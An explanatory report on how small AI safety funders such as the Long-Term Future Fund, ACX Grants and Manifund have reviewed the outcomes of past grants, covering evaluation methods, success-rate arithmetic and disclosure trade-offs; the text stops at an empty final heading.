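# What small AI safety funders have found out about their past grants

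## What a grant retrospective is and which small funders have published one

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Donors can support it through funds that split the money into small grants. A donor choosing among these funds will want to know how many of their past grants led to anything, and how anyone can tell. A grant retrospective is meant to help answer these questions. It is a published review of what came of a set of past grants, written after the recipients have spent the money. Few such reviews exist. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed one fund's early grants and was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done so.

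### Three funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) ran from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body within the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes the fund's remit as broadly longtermist, meaning anything that might affect the distant future, and adds that in its last few years the fund dealt mostly with AI risk. The fund relied largely on part-time grant managers who spent most of their working time on the kind of project they were funding.

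Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, runs ACX Grants, which funds readers' charitable and scientific projects with his own money and other donors' contributions. According to the blog's *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (2025), applicants could expect most grants to be between $5,000 and $50,000. The first two rounds, announced in late 2021 and early 2024, cost about $3 million together, and little of that went to AI safety. At most seven of the 73 entries in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) concern AI safety; the others include a deworming drug, anti-mosquito drones and mobile slaughterhouses for Ugandan pig farmers. In the third round, Alexander and the other donors funded 42 of 654 applications, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). AI safety donors still have a reason to look at the programme, because Alexander asks all grantees for updates and has asked the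 first cohort twice.

Manifund is a charity that grew out of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts. Since 2023 it has practised regranting, which means giving chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement. It started with 14 regrantors, who had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Their grants don't need a committee's approval, but Manifund's staff check that each one is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026, totalling $5.1 million.

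These funders and their reviewers know each other. Manifold received seed money from the first ACX round, Manifund now administers ACX Grants, and Sempere, the LTFF's outside reviewer, has been both an ACX grantee and a Manifund regrantor. Sempere left five grants unrated because of a perceived conflict of interest, and any competent reviewer in a field this small would probably have some conflicts.

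### What the money buys

A small AI safety grant mostly buys somebody's time. In August 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave one person $23,000 to spend a year improving their technical skills. This is an upskilling grant, which pays someone to learn the skills needed for AI safety work. A Manifund regrantor paid $32,000 in 2025 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, and another added $600 to a researcher's budget so they could present a poster in Tokyo. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* records that, in the first ACX round, Alexander gave $5,000 to a doctoral student interested in existential risk to cover travel and lost income while interviewing for professorships.

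The other common use of these grants is to fund the first few months of a new organisation. EA Funds argues that whether a pilot project runs at all often depends on getting a first $25,000, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size.

Neither use of the money leaves much to inspect. Someone who has spent six months reading papers and writing practice code may be much better prepared for a research job but have nothing to show an outsider. The funders also practise hits-based giving: they make many risky grants, expecting most to achieve little and a few large successes to justify the whole. EA Funds warns donors to the LTFF's successor that most grants will bring modest returns or none. A list of failed projects is therefore weak evidence against such a fund. Judging it by its own standard would require a list of all its grants and an assessment of how much the successes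 achieved.

### Why a grant was made, and what came of it

Funders publish a lot about their grants that could be mistaken for a retrospective. For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) issued payout reports in which its managers explained why they had made each grant. The LTFF's *April 2019* (2019) covers 21 grantees and $875,150, and its *August 2019* (2019) covers another 13 grantees. In the August round, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its summary. These reports make the case for each grant when the grantee has barely begun, so they contain no results.

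A reviewer still needs a record of what the grantee planned and what the fund hoped for, to compare with the outcome. That record also has gaps. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers eleven months in which the LTFF paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million. In that period, 25 grantees asked for anonymity in the public report and 13 more asked to be left out of it. They may have had good reasons, but an outsider who wants to know how those 38 people got on has no names to start from.

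A process evaluation reviews how a funder makes decisions rather than what its grants achieved. It covers who reads the applications, how the managers vote and how they handle conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes that charity's work as "evaluations of evaluators", and the LTFF was among the funds the charity evaluated. Sound procedure is some reason to expect good grants, but a donor can't tell from it whether the grants were good.

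### Four ways to find out what happened

Suppose a fund pays Mara, a physics graduate, $40,000 in early 2022 for six months of learning and independent research. (The grant is invented, but six-month research stipends are common, and *The Grant Decision Boundary*, from the Long-Term Future Fund, puts one first in its fictionalised list of borderline cases.) A second donor gives her another $40,000 that year. She writes one draft, shows it to two mentors and never publishes it. In 2023 she takes a job at an AI safety research institute. In 2025 she leaves with three colleagues to start a new group, which raises $4 million in 2026. Was the 2022 grant a success?

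One way to find out what a grantee produced is to search for public traces of the work, as Sempere did for 23 LTFF grants. Sempere briefly searched Google and two forums where people in the field post their work, mostly without contacting anyone. A reviewer who tried this on Mara in 2024 would find no paper or post, and would probably put her in Sempere's category for such cases, "very little information". The method takes little effort and needs nobody's permission, but as Sempere acknowledged, a reviewer can't distinguish a grantee who produced nothing from one who produced something and kept it off the internet.

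For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* in 2022, Alexander asked grantees to describe their progress and score it from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". Mara, who learned what she had set out to learn, might give herself an 8. This is self-evaluation, in which the funder or the grantee rates its own work. It is biased because a grantee like Mara may want another grant, and some ACX grantees used the same updates to appeal for money or staff. The scores may also be hard to compare. If each grantee measures against their own expectations, a modest applicant will score higher than a boastful one for identical work.

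Or Mara may not reply. Non-response means that a grantee sends no update or does not answer a survey, so the outcome is unknown. Silence does not always mean failure, even though people like to report good news. When Alexander asked again in 2025, many grantees said that the earlier request had landed in their spam folders.

For some of the grantees who did not respond in 2025, Alexander used a third source, their later jobs, which are often listed on LinkedIn or an employer's website. Mara does very well by this measure, since she was working in the field within about a year of the grant. Later jobs suit upskilling grants better than publications do, because the grants were meant to lead to careers. But a job title doesn't show whether the grant helped the person get the job, or whether their work is any good.

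The newest method is to value a grant by the money its recipient raised later, as an investor would value an early stake in a company. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) does this for a single project from 2023. A reviewer could apply the same method to Mara, who raised $80,000 in 2022 and whose group raised $4 million in 2026. Since she is one of four founders, the reviewer would credit a quarter of the $4 million, or $1 million, to the work that began with her stipend. That is 12.5 times the $80,000 she raised, so the reviewer would value the fund's $40,000 grant at $500,000.

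The quarter is a guess. If the reviewer had credited her with a twentieth, because the other three founders brought the reputation, the same $40,000 would be worth $100,000. The valuation also depends on money raised later, which reflects what later funders believed about the group, and they could be wrong. Manifund is interested in the method because it hopes to turn such valuations into actual payments through retroactive funding, which pays for work after it is done, according to how well it turned out. Early donors could then sell their "stake" and fund something new.

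So the same grant is rated as unknown, an 8 out of 10, a clear success and a twelvefold return. All four ratings describe what Mara did after the grant. A donor would also want to know the grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The grant may only have brought her to the institute a year earlier than a doctorate would have, or it may have kept her from a career in finance. Her publications, her own score, her job and her group's bank balance would be the same in either case.

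Funders do consider whether a project could get money elsewhere when they choose grants. Alexander recalled that some reviewers in the first ACX round argued for turning down excellent applicants because a better-suited funder would surely fund them, and if it didn't, it must know of a reason not to. Austin Chen of Manifund has said that regranting should move money to projects that would not otherwise have it. But a reviewer looking back can only estimate what would have happened without the grant, usually by asking the grantee to imagine it.

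### Hit rates and chosen cases

Most donors would look first at the hit rate, the share of reviewed grants rated a success. This rate depends on how the reviewer defines success and which grants they count. Suppose a fund reviews 20 grants and finds 8 successes and 6 failures, while the other 6 grantees never answer. If the reviewer counts silence as failure, the hit rate is 8 in 20, or 40%. If they drop the silent grantees, it is 8 in 14, or 57%. If all six silent grantees succeeded, the true rate is 14 in 20, or 70%.

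The number of grants can overstate the number of projects funded. Manifund's 331 grants went to 201 projects because several regrantors often back the same one. Five regrantors gave to the research organisation Forethought in February 2026, for example, so a tally of successful grants would count a success there five times.

Some retrospectives can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because the reviewer chose which grants to discuss. Jesse Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, discussed three Manifund grants that the charity's staff liked and three that they thought were a poor fit for the programme. Richardson marked grants down when the recipient already had plenty of other funders, so a poor fit was not necessarily a bad project. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents six "top hits", picked with the help of an AI agent that ranked the past regrants. It argues that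 under hits-based giving a few successes can be enough to justify a programme. That may be true if the successes are large enough and the grants caused them, but a list of successes doesn't show how often regrants fail.

Published reviews of what came of these funders' grants include the following six.

| Review | Date | Who rated | Number of grants | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | June 2021 | An outside researcher, working alone | 23 LTFF grants | Brief searches for public traces |
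| Astral Codex Ten | 2022 | The grantees | 40 entries | Written updates, with self-scores from 1 to 10 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2025 | Alexander, commenting on grantees' own accounts | 73 entries | Written updates; websites and LinkedIn for some who did not reply |
| Richardson | 2025 | A Manifund employee | 6 chosen regrants | Judgement of each case, with comments from regrantors and grantees |
| Manifund | 2026 | Manifund staff, using an AI ranking | 6 chosen successes | Recipients' later jobs, output and funding |
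| Manifund | 2026 | Manifund staff | 1 project, backed by four regrantors | Pricing by money raised later |

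## The 2021 outside review of 23 Long-Term Future Fund grants

Sempere published the earliest of these reviews in June 2021. It covers the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and judged the grant on the results. Asking the grantees would have taken much more work, and the review was partly meant to test how much a reviewer could learn from public information. The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who had received grants in both rounds. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) lists $20,000 to Gooen for a forecasting community, and the April round added $70,000.

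Sempere put 23 grants into five categories.

| Rating | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
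| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

The table omits the five grants with a conflict of interest, which totaled $195,000. Some grantees had told Sempere things privately without knowing that an evaluation might follow, and Sempere didn't want to use that information.

### How many of the grants succeeded

Sempere spoke of "a 30 to 40% success rate" but did not show how to get it from the table. The six grants that beat expectations are 26% of all 23, which is below that range, but 35% of the 17 that Sempere could rate. Sempere may have meant the 35% figure, or the range may have been a rough impression.

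Most donors would also count a grant as a success if it did what the fund expected of it. By that definition, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) succeeded. Leaving out the six grants that Sempere could find very little about raises the rate to 11 of 17, or 65%. Across all 23 grants, the successes received $325,750 of the $803,650 granted, or 41%. This is lower than 48% because the six grants with little information were large, averaging about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the other 17.

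The success rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all six grants with unknown outcomes failed, to 74% (17 of 23), if they all succeeded. Adding the five excluded grants, whose outcomes are also unknown to readers, widens the range to between 39% and 79% (11 to 22 successes in 28). This wider range still accounts only for the missing ratings, not for chance in such a small sample.

The true success rate is probably between these extremes. After the review, a commenter on the EA Forum said that a reviewer who finds nothing about a project should report that it is unclear what happened, since the grantee might have fallen ill or taken a better job. Sempere replied that finding nothing still makes success less likely. If 50 of 100 grants succeed, and a search finds traces of 40 of the successes but only 25 of the failures, it finds nothing on 10 successes and 25 failures. A grant with no trace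 then has a 29% chance of having succeeded. These numbers are invented, but if they applied here, about two of the six unknowns would be successes and the overall rate would be 13 in 23, or 57%. The commenter accepted this reasoning and objected only to writing "probably failed" about a named person on such evidence.

The fund paid five grants in November 2018 and 21 in April 2019, for a total of 26, but Sempere's rated and excluded grants come to 28. The most likely explanation is that Sempere included two projects that the Long-Term Future Fund managers recommended in April but private donors paid for. One was $28,000 to give maths olympiad winners copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about rational thinking, and the other was $20,000 for work on preventing burnout. Counting these makes the number of grants match, although the dollar totals still differ by $20,000. The two projects are relevant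 to judging the managers' decisions, but not to working out what the fund's own money achieved.

### Two ratings in the open

Sempere published the reasoning behind only two of the ratings. One was for Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety and received $39,000 in April 2019. Sempere noted that his videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and that the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view. (Two grants of $39,000 over 963,000 views would come to 8 cents.) But Miles also had about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and probably some advertising income, so the fund could not take credit for every view. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap, which would mean crediting the fund with less than a quarter of the views. Sempere rated the grant more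 successful than expected.

Rating the grant from its view counts takes judgement, and Sempere did not say what a view should cost. Views were also an incomplete measure of what the fund was paying for. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended the grant, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that Miles wanted to interest future researchers and not simply reach the largest audience. Miles also said in his application that he wanted to push himself to read the technical literature and eventually become a researcher. Sempere doesn't mention that aim in his published notes, but he does concede that the value of the videos probably depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which is hard to measure.

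Four years later, Chen and Abramovitch gathered some evidence on that point for *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). They asked people in the field whom they thought of as AI safety YouTubers. Nearly everyone named Miles first, and a few said they had careers in AI safety at least partly because of his videos. This kind of influence is much closer to what the fund hoped for, but the evidence for it is a handful of anecdotes from people who had already entered the field.

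Chen and Abramovitch also tried to estimate the channel's value and had the same trouble as Sempere. They estimated that about $1 million, some $300,000 of it from the LTFF, had produced 31.6 million minutes of viewing. They multiplied the viewing time by weights for the quality of the audience, the clarity of the message and how far they themselves agreed with it. They gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and that of another channel, Rational Animations, a 4. Another YouTuber objected that people remember Miles because he was early and shows his face. Giving his audience a 4 as well would cut his score by two thirds. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

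The other published rating is for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, which received $50,000. It ran as an "anticafe", where visitors pay by the minute and tea and most events are free. Kocherga's founder, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, reported 40 to 50 events a month and losses of $1,000 to $3,000 a month in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018). He thought an extra $2,000 a month would make him confident of staying open. At that rate, $50,000 would last a little over two years.

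Sempere contacted only a few grantees, including Matyuhin of Kocherga. Matyuhin replied that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, after which it became financially independent, and that the centre now held 8 to 12 online events a week. That is 35 to 52 a month, about the same as before the grant. Sempere concluded that the case for the centre's impact had changed little in three years, and judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

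If the fund was paying for Kocherga's survival, the rating is fair. But in its application, Matyuhin's team had also planned to hire two more people, improve its workshops and make Kocherga a model for communities in other countries. Habryka hoped the grant would help talented Russians and their ideas reach groups abroad. The published notes don't record whether any of this happened, and Sempere said the case was hard for a non-Russian to evaluate. The fund had also described the project as an offline hub, but by 2021 the pandemic had moved it entirely online. A stricter reviewer could have rated the grant "not as successful as hoped for" on the same facts.

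The date of the review also matters. In a much later comment under *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, Matyuhin wrote that he had left the country after the war in Ukraine began and that the project had been "mostly dead since then". A reviewer in 2023 would have found no lasting centre, through no fault of Matyuhin's. Whether that should lower the rating depends on whether the fund meant to pay for a permanent institution or a few more years of meetings.

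### Expected by whom?

A commenter asked Sempere whether the expectations behind the ratings were the fund's when it made the grant, Sempere's own, or what one would expect from donations of this kind in general. Sempere answered that the grants were too different to compare on one scale, so he had to judge each by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable if the plan changed.

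That rule is sensible for such a mixed set of projects, but the fund had recorded no forecasts to apply it to. The managers' reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund report for April are unusually long and frank. The managers describe their hopes and doubts and say a good deal about the grantees' character, but they don't give the probability that a project would reach a stated result.

The fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to measure and limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He backed the grant because he admired how Turner had taught himself the subject, and because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work. An excellent thesis on side effects would be a clear success by the standard of the application, but by Habryka's view of the topic it might not be worth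 much. A reviewer has to choose between these standards, and outsiders can't tell which one Sempere used.

"Expected" is also ambiguous in another way when grants are risky. A project with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value and a 90% chance of producing none is worth 10 units on average, but its most likely result is zero. If it produces nothing, one reviewer could correctly say that it went as expected, and another could correctly say that it fell short.

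One commenter set aside the unknowns in the table and counted six grants above expectations, five on target and six below. Because the good and bad surprises balanced, the commenter concluded that the fund had a good sense of how its grants would turn out. That would follow if the managers had written down their expectations in advance. But Sempere reconstructed those expectations two years later, when the outcomes were known, so the balance may reflect Sempere's marking as much as the managers' foresight.

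Readers disagreed about whether the result was good news. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be a sign that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Another commenter at first thought the grants had gone so well that the fund must be taking too little risk, but later decided that this instinct was probably wrong. A third wanted an extra category for grants that did extremely well, since one of those could matter more than all the others.

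### Who did well, and who was hard to find

Sempere observed that grantees with past experience of the work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. This suggests a path where people start something unpaid, show they can do it, and get funding later. Sempere said this path has trade-offs but didn't list them. An obvious one is that it shuts out people who can't afford to work for free. A commenter who had read the full set of ratings agreed about experience, and added that it meant having done something valuable before rather than seeming prestigious.

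The pattern is plausible, but the method would tend to produce it even if it weren't real. People with a record in the field usually have a blog, a channel or a list of papers, so a quick search will find their next success. A newcomer may leave equally good work in a shared document, where a search could miss it. The full ratings are private, so outsiders can't check how much of the difference comes from this.

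Answering questions in the comments, Sempere described a few more patterns:

- Individuals did better than organisations, but there were few organisations to compare.
- Most of the individual researchers had done visibly well, and those who hadn't seemed to have started with vaguer plans. Sempere admitted that hindsight might make a failed plan look vague, and had not seen the applications themselves.
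- Conferences and workshops generally took place as promised.
- Only one of the grants was for upskilling.

The last point limits how useful the review is to a donor today, since one case can't show how such grants tend to turn out.

Sempere at first leaned towards treating a lack of information about a grantee as a sign of failure, but then followed up on some of the grants and found that a number of them had produced work that was unpublished, hard for outsiders to understand or hard to find. This is good evidence against counting all six unknowns as failures, though Sempere did not say how many such cases there were.

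The difficulty was predictable in 2019. In a thread that began with the question *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a reader remarked that most of that year's independent AI safety researchers had little or no online presence. Turner was one of two exceptions. Habryka replied that the fund received few applications from people who were active online, and that some grantees had come through another manager's personal network. Another participant argued that researchers who don't write up their work give others nothing to build on, and deserve some scepticism unless they have already done good research. On that view, an unpublished result is partly a failure even if the research went well, so searching for public traces is a fairer test than it first appears.

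### Whether to publish the ratings

Sempere wrote an assessment of every rated grant and showed the document to some of the fund's managers, who in some cases found it at least somewhat useful. Before publishing, Sempere considered five options, ranging from releasing everything to releasing only the totals. The options in between included leaving out the most embarrassing ratings or all the negative ones. Sempere chose to release the totals and two examples, Miles and Matyuhin, because Miles was a fairly public figure and Sempere could ask Matyuhin for permission.

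Sempere held back the rest mostly out of concern for the grantees. He expected some to find a public rating unfair, stressful or intrusive. A researcher with nothing to show might already feel bad about it, and others might treat them worse after reading a negative review. Most had presumably taken a risky bet in good faith. The ratings were also speculative, and a mistake would do the most harm to the person being rated.

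One commenter objected that a 30 to 40% success rate isn't very informative when readers can't see what Sempere classified as a failure. The commenter also wanted similar figures for other funders, so that donors could tell whether the rate was high or low. The first objection is reasonable, especially because both published cases are successes, so readers have never seen why a grant was placed in either of the two lower categories.

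Other commenters looked for a compromise. One suggested removing the names, but the fund had already published a description of each project, and one like "video content on AI alignment" would identify the grantee. Another proposed letting each grantee veto publication. At least one 2019 grantee offered to have their evaluation published. There was also a worry that routine public ratings would discourage people from applying, particularly to a fund that backs speculative work.

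Sempere thought it was generally fair to evaluate organisations publicly, and a commenter said the same of any organisation that asks the public for money. In the two rounds, three organisations received $300,000, close to 30% of all the money: the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does AI safety research; and Ought, which was trying to apply ideas from AI safety to practical tools. Sempere could have published the ratings of any of the three that were not among the exclusions without exposing private individuals, and readers would have had more examples to check.

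EA Funds moved further towards privacy later that year by making public reports optional for its grantees. In the discussion under *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, a donor asked for at least the total spent on each type of grant, such as grants for individuals' mental health. A fund manager liked the idea, but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even very broad categories.

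The fund welcomed the review. The executive director of EA Funds encouraged more people to criticise its work and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that earned more than 120 points from the EA Forum's readers, whatever its conclusion, but admitted that people could game such a scheme.

### A fund that had already changed

Several readers warned that the fund had changed between 2018 and 2021, and Sempere added the warning to the post. The grants came from an early, rather improvised period. For the November round, the fund's managers ran a very short application process to finish before the end-of-year giving season, and they left some promising applications unfunded because they had no time to evaluate them. In April, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led them to reopen applications for another two weeks. By 2021 the fund had different managers and, in Sempere's view, may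 have moved slightly towards projects whose results are easier to see.

Judging by the fund's descriptions, about 16 of the 28 projects were directly about AI safety or AI policy. The others included a biosecurity summit, forecasting websites and the Moscow centre. Sempere did not break the ratings down by subject, so donors can't work out a success rate for the AI safety grants alone.

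## What the Long-Term Future Fund checked and published about its own grants

Sempere rated 23 of the more than 820 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made. For nearly all the rest, only the grantees and the fund's managers could say what happened.

### Checking past grants when grantees reapplied

In 2019 a reader of the fund's write-ups asked whether it had a plan for follow-ups, and what success would look like for each grant. A fund manager replied that follow-ups would be good, but the managers were short of time and doing them well would take continuous contact with grantees. The fund might one day employ someone half-time to do it. Until then, the manager planned to look at a past grant in detail when its recipient applied for another. The manager thought that many grantees would probably reapply, and that a check would be more careful if a funding decision depended on it.

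This worked fairly well for Alex Turner, the doctoral student whose research on side effects the fund first supported in 2019. By April 2023 the fund had approved five more grants to Turner or his team, worth about $427,000. Habryka explained in the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) that he still disagreed with Turner's research directions, but that Turner had produced more insight than expected from an approach Habryka had thought fruitless. Habryka wanted to reward work that showed he had been partly wrong, and called the grants to Turner probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. He regretted that Turner had presented his results on why AI systems might seek power so formally that people kept overestimating their strength.

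Habryka had followed this work for four years, so he could judge it better than an outsider with a search engine could. Other renewals were based on less knowledge of the results. The same report covers a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of how to make learning systems safe and had received a similar sum in late 2020. Habryka had read little of Kosoy's central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied mainly on references and on Kosoy's contributions to online discussions.

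Grantees who reapply are also a skewed sample. Mara, the invented physics graduate who found a research job about a year after her stipend, would have had no reason to apply again. Neither would someone who studied for six months, decided that the field wasn't for them and went back to writing banking software. Suppose that of 100 people with upskilling grants, 40 get a job in the field, 30 leave it and 30 apply for more money. The managers would look closely at the last 30 and could easily miss what happened to the other 70. The manager's point about stakes also applies to grantees, who have the most reason to make the last grant look good when money depends on the check.

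The fund had some information about grantees who never applied again. The Centre for Effective Altruism required all grantees to report how they had spent their money, and managers looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or seemed to have gone especially well or badly. A manager who described these checks wanted them to be more systematic, but thought many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation, so a fuller review would have to cover a subset. That needn't have been much of an obstacle, since a random sample of 40 grants would be enough to estimate the share that succeeded to within about 15 percentage points.

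In December 2020, a reader asked whether the LTFF's managers forecast the potential outcomes of grants. The manager who answered thought that the scores managers gave to applications had much of the value of a detailed forecast. The manager suggested looking at how past grants that managers had scored very differently had turned out, so that the fund could learn whether to wait for consensus or to fund anything that one manager was excited about.

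By 2024 the fund leaned towards backing grants that one manager was excited about. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for the AI safety field. The primary investigator strongly supported the grant, two other managers who had examined it doubted that it met the fund's bar, and it passed on a vote. Zhang and colleagues argue that one person's enthusiasm is a better guide to rare large successes than mild approval from the group. They may well be right, but they offer no figures from past grants to support this.

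### Far more grants, and no more time

Asya Bergal wrote *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) as she prepared to step down as chair. The fund had grown quickly, from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She had hoped that they would write up grants anyway, but admitted that they obviously wouldn't without her encouragement. She saw a trade-off between sharing knowledge and making more good grants, and she preferred to make more good grants.

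Following up on its grants would probably have cost the fund little compared with the grants themselves. At three hours a grant, checking all 263 would take about 790 hours, or 40 weeks for the half-time employee the fund had considered in 2019. If that person cost $60,000, the fund would have spent less than 1% of the $9.1 million it granted that year. Both the hours and the salary are guesses, but the cost would look large only if they were several times too low. One manager later said that better public retrospectives would be among their top priorities if they had more time.

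### The planned evaluation of upskilling grants

Upskilling grants were by now a regular part of the fund's work. The grant list that the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) published with its April 2023 report has 22 entries from September 2022 onwards that mention upskilling. These grants range from $3,600 to $96,000 and total about $605,000. Eight of the recipients are anonymous.

A reader of the report asked what fraction of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work in the subject several years later. The answer would affect how readily the reader recommended this path to others, and other grantmakers also wanted to know. The fund replied that it had nothing public on this. It had taken some "lightweight measures" internally, and thought the grants often helped people get into useful work sooner, sometimes in a different area from the one they studied. It didn't say what these measures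 were or how many people they covered.

The fund also said it was evaluating past grants, particularly those for upskilling. It expected to publish the evaluations eventually and hoped to share data within a few months. It wanted outside groups to do most of the work, to reduce bias and make the results easier to share. It thought these groups would probably come from the wider effective altruism movement, because they would know which outcomes mattered. Such evaluators would have less at stake than the fund's managers, but they would probably share many of the managers' views about which jobs are useful, and some might want a grant in the future.

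The fund said there was little long-term data because it had been making such grants for only a year or two. The reader pointed out that the first seemed to date from early 2019, when Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study AI techniques before a doctorate. The fund agreed, explained that it had only recently begun making many of these grants, and promised to tell the evaluation team about the early ones.

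No such evaluation seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement doesn't mention one, and neither does the post in which EA Funds introduced its successor and called the old fund "highly impactful". The managers may have finished the work and kept it private, or the outside groups may never have started. Enough time has now passed for an evaluation, since someone who began a stipend in late 2022 has had four years to find a job.

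### Fourteen out of eighteen

The closest thing to a published result is a fund manager's comment in an online discussion. The manager had spent about 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing work that the manager considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks. The manager couldn't quickly work out what the other four were doing.

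If the manager judged those 14 correctly, the true rate for this group is between 78% (14 of 18) and 100%, depending on the missing four. Extending the result to all early-career grantees requires treating the 18 as a random sample. If the missing four all count as failures, the true rate for all early-career grantees could then be anywhere from about 55% to 91%, given the sampling error. But the manager didn't say how they picked the 18. If these were the names that came to mind first, the rate for everyone else could be well below that range.

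The manager found nobody who had definitely left the field, which is a little suspicious. One would expect a few of 18 people at the start of their careers to have gone into ordinary software jobs. Those who did are probably among the four the manager couldn't find, because someone in the field can more easily find people who are still in it.

Unless the manager's choice of names was badly skewed, the count is still evidence that most of the fund's early-career grantees stayed in relevant work. If only half had stayed, fewer than 2% of random samples of 18 would include 14 or more who did. The count doesn't show how much the grants contributed. If 11 of the 18 would have reached such work anyway, the grants account for only three of the 14, and nobody knows whether the right number is 11 or 2.

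The discussion was about "bycatch", a fishing term that here means people whom the field attracts but has no real use for. The manager thought the fund's grantees were especially likely to become bycatch, and so took the result as moderately good news, but warned that it shouldn't change other people's minds much. Someone replied that grantees were the least likely to become bycatch, because they were the most persistent and accomplished of the fund's applicants.

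The fund's acceptance rates somewhat support this reply. It approved 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 19% in the following eleven months. If the reply is right, the 14 are evidence that the managers could pick determined people, and weaker evidence that the money helped them. The managers could have tested this by spending another 20 minutes checking on applicants they had narrowly rejected. If about 14 in 18 of them were also doing relevant work, the grants would probably have made little difference.

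### Three outcomes and some favourites

The fund did publish a few results. Of the 141 grants in their report, Zhang and colleagues discussed seven at length and added a note on "Outcomes" to three of them:

- Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. He reported that the money let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications, and four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to accepted him. He also graduated early and didn't need the whole grant.
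- Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing. He published a paper and a set of tests on whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. By and large, they didn't.
- Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn their research on steering language models into conference publications. Two preprints were available, but as far as Zhang knew, no conference or journal had yet published either.

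The third note openly mentions a goal that the grantees had not yet reached. But these three grants are only 2% of the 141 and about 1.5% of the money. Zhang and colleagues highlighted the seven because they found them interesting and thought they covered a wide range of the fund's work. According to a footnote, the seven are probably unrepresentative of the average grant.

Another of the write-ups describes a disagreement about a grant's results. For two years the fund had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months. Smith's team had recently published work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, counted this work and similar research at the AI company Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly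 objected that Anthropic's work, which came out at about the same time, was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on and the independent work did not. Zhang found this plausible but lacked the expertise to settle it. If the senior researcher is right, the fund paid for a result that the field was about to get in a better form anyway.

Managers could also differ over how successful a grant had been. Bergal named seven public grantees who stood out to her as "great", starting with Manifold Markets, a forecasting site whose founders received $200,000 from the fund in early 2022. Zhang, who had investigated that grant, wrote in a June 2023 addendum of having "grown more confused" about its value. Manifold was doing as well as expected or somewhat better, but money had become scarcer, so the grant now looked more expensive. Zhang still thought another grant,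 $71,000 to Solomon Sia for advice on how the United States regulates prediction markets, had been a good bet, but couldn't decide how happy to be with the result.

Bergal's list includes a podcast, a forecasting tournament, a training programme and several established researchers, but nobody whose grant was only for upskilling. The fund's web page also listed "featured grants with outstanding outcomes", a heading that shows the fund chose them because they had gone well. A short notice, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, has since replaced that page and links to a legacy version.

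### The closure and the new fund

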